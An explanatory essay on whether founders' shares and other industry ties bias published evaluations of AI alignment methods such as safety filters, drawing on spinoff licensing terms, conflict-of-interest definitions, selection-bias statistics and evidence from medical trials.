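# Commercial spinoffs and conflicts of interest in academic AI alignment research

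## Alignment research, university spinoffs and conflicts of interest

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers or users intend, and how to notice when they do not. The companies that build large AI models do much of this work, and so do universities. Some academics who invent alignment methods or design tests for them also own shares in companies that sell the methods or tests. Two such companies are Arena, a Berkeley spinoff that ranks AI models and takes money from companies it ranks, and Gray Swan, an AI security company with founders from Carnegie Mellon University.

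Nobody appears to have directly measured whether such ties bias the published evidence about alignment methods. Any answer therefore has to rely on evidence from related fields, much of it from medicine, where researchers have studied the same concern for decades.

### Alignment methods and how researchers test them

An alignment method is a technique for making an AI system act as intended, or for detecting when it does not. Some methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, change the model itself. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second predicts people will like. A safety filter is a separate program that scores each request and answer for danger and blocks any that score above a threshold. Interpretability tools examine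 the model's internals. For example, a probe is a simple statistical classifier that uses the numbers inside the network as it produces an answer to estimate whether that answer is deceptive.

Researchers show that a method works by comparing it with a baseline (an existing method it should beat) on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). To test a new filter, they might collect 500 requests for dangerous help, disguise them with known tricks for evading safeguards, and count how many get a harmful answer with the new filter, with an older filter and with no filter. They would also test some harmless requests, because a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score on the first test but be useless.

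The published result may be two numbers per method, but it depends on many decisions. These include which attacks to use, where to set the threshold, how much effort to spend tuning the older filter, and who or what judges whether an answer is harmful (often another language model). Most of these decisions have several defensible options, and the people who run the test usually make all of them.

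### From invention to company

A spinoff is a company founded to sell something that began as university research. In the United States, the first question is who owns the invention. Before the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, inventors had to assign inventions from federally funded research to the government, according to the Milken Institute's *Bayh Dole FAQ*. Under the U.S. Code's *Disposition of rights*, a university may now choose to keep title to these inventions, but it must share royalties with the inventor. Title still belongs first to the inventor, as the Supreme Court held in *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), so universities have their staff sign inventions over to them.

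Under Carnegie Mellon University's (2026) guidelines for spinoffs, the researcher next files an invention disclosure with the technology transfer office and submits a business plan. The university then licenses the technology to the new company. An exclusive licence comes with milestones, such as first sales, and the university can end the exclusivity if the company misses them. In return, the university takes 6% of the company's shares for an exclusive licence to patented technology, 5% for a non-exclusive one, and 3% for software and other technology without a patent. It fixes these percentages when the company has raised $2 million or changes hands, whichever comes first. The company also pays a royalty of 1% or 2% of sales on patented technology after a royalty-free period of up to three years, but pays no royalty on software.

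The software terms probably apply to most alignment methods, which tend to consist of code and a published procedure. For researchers who release their code openly, Carnegie Mellon offers an optional agreement that gives the university 1% and clears the rights for a startup that later builds on the code. Startups now routinely license the university's technology, and 167 have done so since 2008, according to its *Company Creation* page.

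Terms differ a good deal elsewhere. The University of California's *Equity policy* allows the university to accept shares as part payment for a licence, since young companies are short of cash. Columbia Technology Ventures' *Term Sheet Recommendations for Launching University Life Science Startups* (2020) lists a mid-single-digit percentage, protected against dilution through the first large funding round, among the common American arrangements. British universities take more. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Spotlight on Spinouts 2026* (2026) puts their average stake at 16% in 2025, on partial data, down from 25–30% between 2015 and 2019. For software the average was 17% in 2024–25, although a government-commissioned review had recommended 10% or less. The British averages exaggerate the contrast somewhat because they exclude the roughly one third of spinouts in which the university holds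 no shares, and they measure stakes before outside investment dilutes them.

The founders negotiate how to divide their part of the shares. Across about 1,200 UK spinouts, the Royal Academy of Engineering found that individual founders held a mean of 23% and a median of 19% of all shares on the first settled shareholder list. Academics who keep their university posts often hold less than the people who run the company, but practice varies widely. In one anonymised company, the chief executive has 35% and three academics have 5% each; in another, two full-time professors hold 25% and 20%. Investors are wary of large holdings by people who stay in full-time academic jobs. Even so, in 9% of 575 applications to the Academy's fellowship programme, at least one co-founder received shares while committing no working time.

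Carnegie Mellon University gives inventors half of the net proceeds of a licence, so an inventor can earn something without becoming a founder. Founders waive that share and make their own deal with the company. Their deal is usually better if the company survives, since half the proceeds of a 3% stake amount to only 1.5% of the company.

A founder also does not have to leave the university. Carnegie Mellon University considers jobs such as chief executive or chief technical officer all-consuming and expects professors who want them to take leave, normally for no more than two years. A professor who stays can consult, work part time for the company, or chair its board of directors or technical advisory board. The same person can therefore run a university laboratory that tests safety filters and chair the technical advisory board of a company that sells them.

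### An invented professor

In a hypothetical example, a professor develops a safety filter, her university licenses it to a spinoff, and she keeps her post. She holds 10% of the company's shares at its founding, and her stake falls to 8% when investors buy new shares that make up 20% of the enlarged company. The company's valuation, meaning the price per share in the latest round multiplied by the number of shares, is $50 million, so her holding is worth $4 million on paper. She then publishes a paper that tests the company's filter against two rival products.

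If the valuation later rises to $80 million, her holding will be worth $6.4 million. Her gain of $2.4 million would equal twelve years' pay for a professor earning $200,000 a year.

That figure is correct only if $80 million is the value of the existing shares, before new investment. If the $80 million includes $10 million of new investment, the existing shares are worth $70 million and her gain is $1.6 million. She cannot spend any of it until somebody buys her shares, and for many startups that never happens. One paper also doesn't normally determine a valuation. If a favourable result raised the chance of reaching $80 million by ten percentage points, and the valuation otherwise stayed where it was, the result would be worth $240,000 to her on average, which is still more than her salary.

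### A circumstance, not an act

The professor in the example has a conflict of interest, though nothing in the example implies that she did anything wrong. The philosopher Michael Davis set out the standard view of the term in *Conflict of Interest in the Professions* (2001), which he edited with Andrew Stark. In Dudzinski's summary, from a review of the book, a person has a conflict when others rely on that person's judgement and the person has an interest "tending to interfere with the proper exercise of that judgment". Davis counts almost anything as an interest, including loyalties, concerns and emotions. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) quote his passage on this in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, and they stress that having a conflict does not imply acting on it.

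The US Institute of Medicine adopted a similar definition in 2009. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of the Institute's report, defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. The professor's primary interest is valid research. Her secondary interests include her shares and her hopes of promotion and recognition. Most secondary interests are legitimate. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, but the committee stated that money is not necessarily more corrupting than other secondary interests.

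Researchers who hear that they have a conflict often reply that they would never let money sway them. The committee answers that outsiders cannot check this, because a study involves many small decisions and even a full review of them would seldom reveal a motive. A better reply is that people should judge the researchers' results, not their finances. The committee answers that many of the people who depend on a result cannot assess it, and that those who can may do so only after the damage is done. The case for judging by results is stronger in machine learning than in medicine, because another group can rerun a benchmark far more cheaply than a clinical trial, provided that the authors have released their code and data and that someone does rerun it.

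Conflicts also vary in severity. The National Academies judge severity by the likelihood of undue influence (how valuable the secondary interest is, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the person has) and by the harm that could follow (what is at stake, how many people it affects, and how accountable the person is). Their example of a valuable interest is equity in a small biotechnology company, which a single trial can make far more valuable or worthless. The hypothetical professor scores high on all three measures of likelihood because her possible gain is large compared with her salary, she has been with the company since its founding, and she chooses the attacks and baselines herself. The possible harm depends on who relies on the paper, and it is greater if the filter is meant to keep a powerful model from helping with weapons than if it guards a homework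 helper.

Founder equity is only one kind of industry tie. The others include:

- Salary from a company, sometimes alongside a university post.
- Consulting fees and seats on boards. A consulting contract over several years or a place on a scientific advisory board creates more risk than a single speaking fee, in the judgement of the National Academies, because the relationship lasts longer and goes deeper.
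- Research funding from a company, as a grant or a contract.
- Computing power, data or access to models that outsiders cannot otherwise study. Bosten and Kleinberg argue that research on language technology now depends on companies for data and computing power, and that this dependence makes universities vulnerable.
- The hope of a future job. Contact with possible recruits is one of the things companies gain from working with universities, and a doctoral student who expects to apply to an AI company next year has a reason not to embarrass it. No money has changed hands, so a form that asks about payments will miss this tie, although it fits Davis's definition.

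The university can have a conflict too. The Institute of Medicine's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* (2009) uses the term "institutional conflict of interest" for cases where the finances of an institution or its senior officials put the institution's decisions at risk. The source can be patents, shares in companies, large gifts, or the private holdings of a dean who also decides on appointments and laboratory space. If the hypothetical professor's university still owns 3% of her company, it gains $900,000 on paper when the company's value rises from $50 million to $80 million. This complicates oversight because the university also has to decide how to handle her conflict. The Institute of Medicine noted that independent review is generally harder at the institutional level, since the officials in charge may benefit indirectly from the institution's gains.

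### What bias would mean, and three ways to measure a difference

Bias here is a gap between reported and true performance that would be smaller without the financial tie. Suppose the professor reports that her filter stops 95% of attacks, but it stops only 85% of the attacks that customers face. A team with no shares in the company might still have reported 92% on the same benchmark, because it is too easy for everybody. In that case the tie accounts for three points of the ten-point gap, and the easy benchmark for the other seven. The tie could also lead her to report a lower figure for a rival's product than it deserves.

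Nobody gets to see the paper that the professor would have written without her shares. Researchers therefore compare groups of studies and count how often each group reaches a favourable result. Take these made-up figures:

| | Favourable | Not favourable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 studies with an industry tie | 76 | 24 |
| 100 studies without one | 60 | 40 |

The risk ratio is the share of favourable results among studies with a tie divided by the share among studies without one: 0.76 / 0.60 = 1.27. Studies with a tie are therefore 27% more likely to be favourable. The odds ratio instead compares the odds, which are favourable results divided by unfavourable ones: (76/24) / (60/40) = 2.1. Reading this as "twice as likely" badly overstates the difference. The two measures are close only when the outcome is rare. With 76 and 60 favourable results out of 1,000 each, the risk ratio is still 1.27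 and the odds ratio is 1.29.

An effect size is any measure of how large a difference is, so both ratios are effect sizes. When the outcome is a score rather than a yes or no, researchers mostly use the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores). A common formula converts the odds ratio of 2.1 to a standardised difference of about 0.4, which by the usual rule of thumb is between small (0.2) and medium (0.5).

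A ratio above 1 is not by itself evidence of bias in the sense above. People tend to found companies around methods that work, and companies may prefer to fund studies they expect to succeed, so the 76 and the 60 could both come from accurate papers. A cleaner comparison keeps the method the same and changes the tester. For example, the professor's own group and people who own no part of the company could each test her filter.

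## How a financial stake can change results without fraud

The professor with the safety filter could report real data accurately and still publish a result that is too favourable. She only has to favour the filter in a few of the decisions the test leaves to her, and she may not notice she is doing it.

### One paper, stage by stage

A researcher with a financial stake in a safety filter first chooses what to study. She could test whether the filter stops known tricks for evading safeguards, and she can expect to like the answer. She could just as reasonably measure how many harmless chemistry questions it blocks once a school has used it for a year, but the answer could hurt sales. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found a pattern of this kind in 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities.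 The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, and only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes problems of AI in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial settings. The share was only 6% for the universities, so commercial interests probably explain little of the neglect, unless industry ties have shaped the universities' choices too.

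The researcher then needs a baseline to compare her method against. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering a language model, for instance so that it works a given topic into its answers. Simply asking for the topic in the prompt beat every specialised method tested, including sparse autoencoders, which break down the activity inside a network into many separate features that a user can turn up or down. Anyone who had compared two specialised methods only with each other could have reported that one was better without learning that prompting beats both.

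The effort a researcher puts into the baseline can also change the result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, revisited sparse autoencoders, selecting and labelling the features differently and setting each feature's strength separately. With these changes, the method came close to a standard fine-tuning technique but still performed worse than prompting. Some of the improvement may come from an easier task, since they kept only the best-matching features and screened out those that seemed unlikely to steer the model. Still, a professor who spends a month tuning her own filter and an afternoon tuning a rival's can produce a large gap without doing anything her colleagues would call misconduct. The review *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) reports that such uneven tuning is common in machine learning.

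The researcher also chooses the attacks and the person or program that judges whether an answer is harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers, which two language models had produced under one type of attack. The measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. The older model looked easier to attack than the newer one with one judge (4.4% against 1.9%, a gap that could be chance) and harder with another (3.5% against 7.7%). One member of the team labelled all the answers by hand and found little difference between the models. A second type of attack succeeded far more often according to all eight judges, so the choice of judge matters most when results are close.

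A judge that is equally lenient to every filter makes them all look more effective than they are. If its mistakes differ from one system to the next, it can also distort the comparison between them, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Readers often cannot tell whether this has happened, because 23 of the 76 papers on such testing that Wan and colleagues reviewed did not define harm.

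The professor must also decide when to stop collecting data. Suppose two filters are equally good, and she compares them after each of five equal batches of attacks, stopping as soon as the difference passes the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. She will find a "significant" difference about 14% of the time. She is also more likely to look for a bug in her code after a bad result than after a good one. Correcting real bugs is legitimate, but if she looks mainly after bad results, bugs that favor her filter are more likely to remain.

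By the end she may have results on eight benchmarks but room for only four, so she has to choose which to report. She may write in the abstract that the filter stops 95% of attacks, when it stopped 95% of the attacks in one test set. And if the filter performs worse than other filters, she can decide that the work isn't ready and never publish it. A colleague without shares faces the same choices, but with $2.4 million less at stake.

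### The best of ten equal variants

The number of variants a researcher tries has a calculable effect on her results. Suppose she trains ten variants of a filter, each of which truly stops 90% of attacks, and tests each on its own random sample of 225 attacks. The measured rates will scatter by chance around 90% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, since √(0.9 × 0.1 / 225) = 0.02.

Write the score of variant *i* as μ + s·Zᵢ, where μ is the true rate, s is the standard deviation of the noise, and the Zᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The best score is then μ plus s times the largest draw. One draw falls below x with probability Φ(x), so all N draws fall below x with probability Φ(x)^N. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest draw, and the expected value follows:

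E(N) = ∫ x · N · Φ(x)^(N−1) · φ(x) dx

Here φ is the standard normal density. This is a special case of the formula that Cook (2022) gives in *Order statistics for normal distributions*. Working out the integral numerically gives the following values:

| Variants tried (N) | Expected excess of the best score | With s = 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 s | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 s | 2.3 |
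| 10 | 1.54 s | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 s | 4.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 s | 5.0 |

So if she reports only the best of her ten variants, she will on average report about 93% for a filter that stops 90%. If she tests her rival's filter only once, hers will on average seem about three points better even if the two are equally good. Three ways of training, three thresholds and three model sizes are enough to make 27 variants. The same thing happens when a company tests several private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and publishes only the best score.

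A fresh test removes the gain. She chose the winner because its first error was high by chance, by 3.1 points on average. If she runs it on 225 new attacks, the new error is independent of the old one and averages zero, so the expected score is 90% again. She has to run this test only once and report the result, because drawing new samples until she likes the score would be another case of best-of-N. If the new attacks are as easy as the old ones and the same lenient judge scores them, the test doesn't fix either of those problems. *AxBench* includes a fresh test by choosing the strength of each intervention on half of the instructions and scoring it on the other half.

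The gain is usually smaller than in the table. Researchers tend to test all their variants on the same attacks, so an easy sample helps every variant at once. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the gain halves. Real variants also differ in quality. If their true rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the noise, the best of ten will score about 4.4 points above the average variant, and half of that lead will be genuine. She would be right to prefer that variant, but she would overstate its performance by about 2.2 points.

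Measurements on AI systems agree with the theory. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a language model repeatedly wrote four versions of its own instructions and kept the one that scored best. On held-out questions, the winner's advantage shrank by about as much as a simple noise model predicts.

Leaderboards produce the effect even if every competitor enters only once, because ranking by score favors lucky competitors. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. The top model's first score was off by 2.4 points on average. The full benchmarks have twice as many tasks, so their scores are less noisy. On the full SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks, they estimated that luck added 0.9 points to the leading score. The record on that benchmark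 rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

### A field of honest researchers and a selective funder

The bias described so far comes from the professor's own decisions, but Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that companies can bias a whole field without affecting any researcher's judgement. Their example is a class of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. A group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which takes years. Others measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular beats, which takes days or weeks, and the drugs did well on that measure. The manufacturers funded researchers in the second camp, who, according to Holman and Bruner, had held the same views before they took any industry money. These researchers published a great deal, wrote textbooks and advised the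 regulator, and their measure became the standard one. A large trial later counted deaths and found that the drugs killed patients. Estimates of the number of deaths run to tens of thousands or more.

Their simulation strips this story down to a few rules:

1. Twenty researchers choose between treatment A, which works 50% of the time, and treatment B (the company's drug), which works 45% of the time. Nobody knows these rates.
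2. Each researcher has a method of measuring success, and the methods differ. One may make the drug seem to work 50% of the time, another only 40%. The size of these differences is the field's methodological diversity.
3. In each round, researchers run between 50 and 100 trials of the treatment they currently think better. They update their beliefs by Bayes' rule on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.
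4. Now and then a researcher leaves and a newcomer takes over the method of someone still in the field. The more trials a researcher runs, the likelier the newcomer is to learn from that person.
5. The company gives extra trials to anyone whose method makes its drug look at least a few points better than it is.

The company funds researchers whose methods already favor its drug, without directly changing anyone's beliefs or methods. A researcher whose funding raises their output from 75 trials to 175 has more data to share and becomes more than twice as likely to train the next newcomer. Methods that favor the drug therefore spread, and the field settles on the better treatment less often. Larger grants make this worse. If all researchers use the same methods, there is no effect, because the company has no one to select.

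Adding a public funder can make matters even worse. Suppose it supports everyone who runs more than 75 trials. A researcher with 60 trials of her own and 20 funded by the company qualifies, while an independent colleague with 70 doesn't. In the simulations, the field did better when the public funder ignored industry-funded trials.

### Readers who see a biased sample

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models the tobacco industry's campaign against the evidence on smoking. The scientists in the model all use the same sound method. Everyone knows that action A succeeds half the time. Action B succeeds slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists don't know whether it is better or worse than A. Those who lean towards B test it *n* times per round, share the results with their neighbours and update by Bayes' rule. The model also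 includes policy makers, who run no tests, start out sceptical of B and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist wants the policy makers to keep preferring A.

The propagandist can simply pass on real findings that happen to be misleading. If B succeeds 55% of the time and each study has ten trials, about 26% of studies will show fewer than five successes. Twenty scientists testing B will therefore honestly produce about five such studies per round. In many simulations, the scientists became nearly certain that B was better while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite. The strategy works best when studies are small, the true difference is slight and policy makers consult few scientists. With 100 trials per study, the share of misleading studies falls to about 13%, and with 1,000 trials it falls below 0.1%.

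Alternatively, the propagandist can run studies and publish only the convenient ones. This works better if the studies are tiny. With money to fund 1,000 trials, one big study would almost certainly favour B and be useless to the propagandist. A thousand studies of one trial each would include about 450 in which B failed, and the propagandist could publish only those, each reported accurately.

### How well alignment research fits the models

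The effect Holman and Bruner describe requires a field with diverse methods, rewards for productivity, and companies that choose whom to support. The eight judges' disagreement about the same answers is good evidence of diverse methods. AI research rewards productivity, as other fields do, and company work is influential. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the universities. Companies also have money, jobs and data to offer. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites research by Abdalla and Abdalla showing that most computer science professors in one sample had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) adds that these companies control much of the data that outsiders would need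 to study their products.

The model fits alignment research less well in other ways. The company in the model knows exactly how much each method favors its product, whereas a real company has to guess from published results. The model's researchers never change their methods, but an alignment researcher can swap one automated judge for another in an afternoon. The model also describes a large company choosing among many laboratories, not one professor with shares in a startup. Investors may be closer to the model's company, because they back methods that look good on current tests, and their money pays for engineers and computing power that help those methods spread.

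The conditions for selective sharing seem common. Many benchmarks have a few hundred tasks, leading systems often differ by about a point, and a customer shopping for a safety filter may read little beyond the vendor's website. A vendor that links only to the favourable evaluations is acting like the propagandist. But data is easy to collect in this field. Running ten times as many attacks takes more computing time but puts no patients at risk, and misleading flukes become rare when tests are large enough. Larger tests don't help against the bias in Holman and Bruner's model, because a judge's leniency doesn't shrink as the number of attacks grows.

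Neither model measures how large the effect is in any real field, because the modellers chose the numbers. *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning* (Schöppl, 2025) uses a less simplified model, in which companies either steer research towards uninformative experiments or withhold their own unwelcome results. Industry influence was still a plausible threat in this model, even under optimistic assumptions.

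### Rivals, customers and careers

A company that sells a filter has reasons to be honest about it. Customers may leave if they suffer an attack that the filter should have stopped, and competitors gain by showing that the company's claims are false. Wu and colleagues, for example, published the benchmark and code for *AxBench*, which let Jørgensen and Hansen use the benchmark to argue that sparse autoencoders deserved a better assessment.

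But their reply came 16 months later, a long time in this field. Checks also depend on access to usage logs and incident reports, which the companies running the systems hold and outside researchers mostly can't get. Customers may never notice some successful attacks. A rival who runs the check also has a stake, so readers may end up comparing two biased results. Competition is probably most effective at correcting large errors in widely used public benchmarks, and much less effective at correcting a three-point exaggeration in a paper about a product few outsiders can test.

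A different objection is that academics don't need shares to want good results. Weatherall and colleagues point out that universities reward frequent publication, that positive results are easier to publish than null ones, and that tight budgets push scientists towards small studies. A doctoral student with no shares may need a filter to beat its rivals more than the professor does. If so, founders' equity could add little to the bias in alignment papers, even though that bias could be substantial.

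The best-of-N table shows how that could happen. Suppose an ordinary academic, hoping for a publication, tries 10 variants and reports the best, and a founder with more at stake tries 27. The academic's result is exaggerated by 3.1 points, and the founder's by only 0.9 points more, despite almost three times the work. A study comparing founders with other academics would detect only that 0.9-point difference. The extra incentive may matter more for decisions where an academic has little to lose by being candid, such as whether to publish a result that would ruin the product. Publishing the failure of a well-known method brings an academic some career reward, but a founder who owns shares in the company would lose money by doing it.

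### Reverse causation

If founders did report better results than other researchers, the whole reason could be that researchers tend to start companies around methods that work. Suppose 100 out of 200 alignment methods work well, and researchers start companies around 30 of those and 10 of the others. Then 75% of the company-backed methods work well (30 out of 40), compared with 44% of the rest (70 out of 160). Even if every study were accurate, studies of company-backed methods would be 1.7 times as likely to be favourable.

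The heart drug research shows a problem with this defence. There too, the results led to the money, since companies chose researchers whose findings they already liked. The researchers had not changed their views for pay, but the published evidence was still misleading because the companies had selected a measure that made the drugs look better than they were. Founders and investors who pick a method for its benchmark scores may likewise be unable to tell at the time whether the method is good or the benchmark overstates its quality.

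Founders may also be selecting for luck. If a laboratory has ten equally good projects and starts a company around the one with the best score, that score will be about three points too high before anyone owns a share. A later test by outsiders will then tend to produce a lower score than the founders' original paper, even if the shares never influenced a decision.

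## Sponsorship and investigators' financial ties in medical trials

Medicine has the best evidence on whether money biases published results. The philosopher Sergio Sismondo (2021) writes in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* that researchers have published hundreds of studies of industry influence on clinical trials since the mid-1990s. These studies usually apply the method behind the made-up table of 76 and 60 favourable results to the trials in one area of medicine.

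### The Cochrane review

Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled these counts in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence. The review covers 75 papers, which according to Sismondo compare more than 8,000 trials. Every paper compared drug or device trials that the manufacturer ran or helped pay for with trials that had other sponsors. The search for papers ended in 2015, and Cochrane has not updated the review.

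| Company-sponsored trials compared with others | Papers pooled | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 |
| Conclusions that agree with the trial's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 |

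Company-sponsored trials were 27% more likely to find that the product worked. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence for this figure as moderate, and of the evidence on conclusions as low. The confidence interval for harms is so wide that we can infer almost nothing from it. Another 19 papers covered the size of the measured effects, but their data were reported too differently to pool, so the review shows how often results favour the sponsor but not by how much.

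Reviewers use checklists to grade the quality of medical trials. They check whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments in a truly random order, whether anyone could foresee the next assignment, whether patients dropped out, and whether the researchers left out outcomes they had planned to report. Company-sponsored trials did no worse than others on any of these, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping people in the trial from knowing who gets which treatment. In cancer research, *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* even found that trials with for-profit funding were much less likely to swap one outcome for another (adjusted odds ratio 0.22).

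So if there is a bias, it comes from something the checklists don't measure. A University of Sydney press release (2017) listed possible sources, including how a sponsor frames the question, designs the trial, analyses the data and words the conclusions. In the same release, Lisa Bero, a co-author of the review, called for assessment tools that take funding into account. Lundh's group in Denmark has been building one, and the main publication on it was expected in 2026, according to Cochrane Denmark and CEBMO's *Annual Report 2025*. But the trials would also do well on the checklists if they were accurate and the companies' products worked better.

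The evidence on wording is mixed. Conclusions matched results less often in company-sponsored trials (0.83 in the table), but that figure comes from only six papers. *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* cites a meta-analysis by Chiu and colleagues that found no more spin in industry-sponsored research than elsewhere (risk ratio 1.08, interval 0.87 to 1.34).

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) covers the 600 most cited trials of those years, the ones doctors are most likely to have heard of. Conclusions favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials with only industry funding (92%) and in 85 of the 106 with mixed funding (80%). The odds ratio is 2.9, but trials with only industry funding were just 1.15 times as likely as those with mixed funding to favour the sponsor.

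These figures are weaker evidence of bias than they look. Both groups of trials had company funding, because the comparison excludes trials without it, which had no sponsor to favour. Trials that show a new drug working also attract more citations than trials that show it failing, which raises both percentages. The sample also includes non-randomised trials, 98% of which favoured the sponsor. Siena and colleagues say that their results don't necessarily prove industry bias. They also found that data were available to others for only one of the 303 industry-only trials, so outsiders would struggle to check for bias.

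### Payments to the investigator

Company sponsorship of a trial is a poor proxy for a personal financial interest, such as a professor's shares. The sponsor's money goes to a hospital or university, and the investigator may gain nothing from it beyond a publication. Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017) tried to separate sponsorship from investigators' personal financial ties in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*.

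They drew a random sample of 195 drug trials published in leading clinical journals in 2013. For each trial, they checked whether the first or last author had personally received anything from the drug's manufacturer, such as consulting fees, speaking fees, travel, a salary or shares, or held a patent related to the study. Research grants did not count. Besides reading the investigators' declarations, they searched the investigators' other papers, Google, a public database of payments to doctors and the US patent office. These searches found undeclared ties for 34 investigators.

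Investigators had financial ties in 132 of the trials, and 103 of these (78%) were positive, meaning that the drug met the trial's main goal. Of the 63 trials without ties, 33 (52%) were positive. The risk ratio is about 1.5 and the odds ratio is 3.2.

Companies had also funded most of the trials with ties, so the ties could have been just a marker for company funding. But when Ahn and colleagues adjusted for funding source, the odds ratio was 3.57 (interval 1.7 to 7.7), no smaller than before. Also adjusting for the trial's phase, size, specialty, comparison treatment and several other features gave 3.37.

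This is closer to the professor's situation because the money reaches the person making decisions about the study, but it still differs considerably. Consulting was the most common tie (39% of investigators), while only 10% owned stock and 5% held a relevant patent, and the analysis combines all of these. The professor's case, in which a university or public agency pays for the research and the investigator has a private stake in the product, was rare. About 60 of the trials had no industry funding, and investigators had ties in about 19 of those. The odds ratio within this group was 2.53, but the interval runs from 0.42 to 15, which is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

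Other studies of investigators' ties have produced conflicting results, as Lundh and Bero (2017) noted in *The ties that bind*, an editorial on Ahn's paper. They attributed this partly to the overlap between personal ties and company funding. In hand surgery, *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* found no relationship between conflicts and pro-funder results in 178 trials. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counted 11 studies of sponsorship across the surgical specialties; five found an association and six did not. Many of these samples were chosen arbitrarily, so the null results don't refute Ahn, but they suggest that the size of the effect depends on the field.

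### Shares

Very few studies separate share ownership from other ties. The most useful, *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017), examined 509 trials from three leading medical journals. In 81 of them, at least one author declared shares in the funding company. Results were favourable in 61 of these trials (75%), compared with about 40% of the rest.

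They then put funding source and the various kinds of financial tie into one statistical model. Owning shares was the only factor that still mattered, with an odds ratio of 3.53 (interval 1.59 to 7.86). The odds ratio dropped to 1.02 for for-profit funding and to 0.89 for personal fees. They reason that a good result can raise the value of shares directly, whereas a consultant keeps the fee whatever the trial finds.

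That result closely fits the worry about founder equity, but there is little data to separate the effect of shareholding from that of company funding. None of the 244 trials with non-profit funding had a shareholder among the authors, and companies fully funded 74 of the 81 trials with a shareholder author. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado warn that the factors are not fully independent. Company employees were authors on 113 of the 148 for-profit trials, so many of the shareholders were probably employees with stock in their company rather than academics. An earlier study of major cardiovascular trials found no link between stock ownership and results, which Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado suggest may reflect poorer disclosure at the time.

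An academic inventor is more likely to fall into the patent and royalty categories, but these contain too few trials to support any conclusion. Authors declared a licensed patent in 19 trials, 11 of them favourable, and royalties in eight, three of them favourable.

Because these studies report odds ratios for a common outcome, they look more dramatic beside Cochrane's 1.27 than they should. Converting the raw counts makes them easier to compare:

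| Comparison, before any adjustment | Favourable in the first group | Favourable in the second | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator has a tie, or has none (Ahn and colleagues) | 78% | 52% | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| An author owns shares, or none does (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado) | 75% | 40% | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Only industry funding, or mixed funding (Siena and colleagues) | 92% | 80% | 1.15 | 2.9 |

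### How a sound trial can favour its sponsor

A trial can pass every item on a quality checklist and still be a poor test, most easily through the choice of what to compare the drug with. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) reviewed head-to-head trials of these and similar schizophrenia drugs. In 90% of the company-sponsored trials, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's own drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions when different companies paid for them.

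The drugs cannot all be better than one another, so the quality of the sponsors' products can't easily explain this pattern. Heres and colleagues pointed to choices that each look reasonable in isolation, such as the doses, how quickly doctors raised them, which patients could enter, and how the abstract described the results. A rival drug will seem less effective if it is given at a low dose, and will seem to have worse side effects if the dose is high or raised too fast. A professor in alignment research would introduce a similar bias by spending a month tuning her own filter and an afternoon tuning the rival's.

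*Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones* examined 61 trials of one class of diabetes drugs and similarly found that results were less favourable when a competitor had sponsored the trial.

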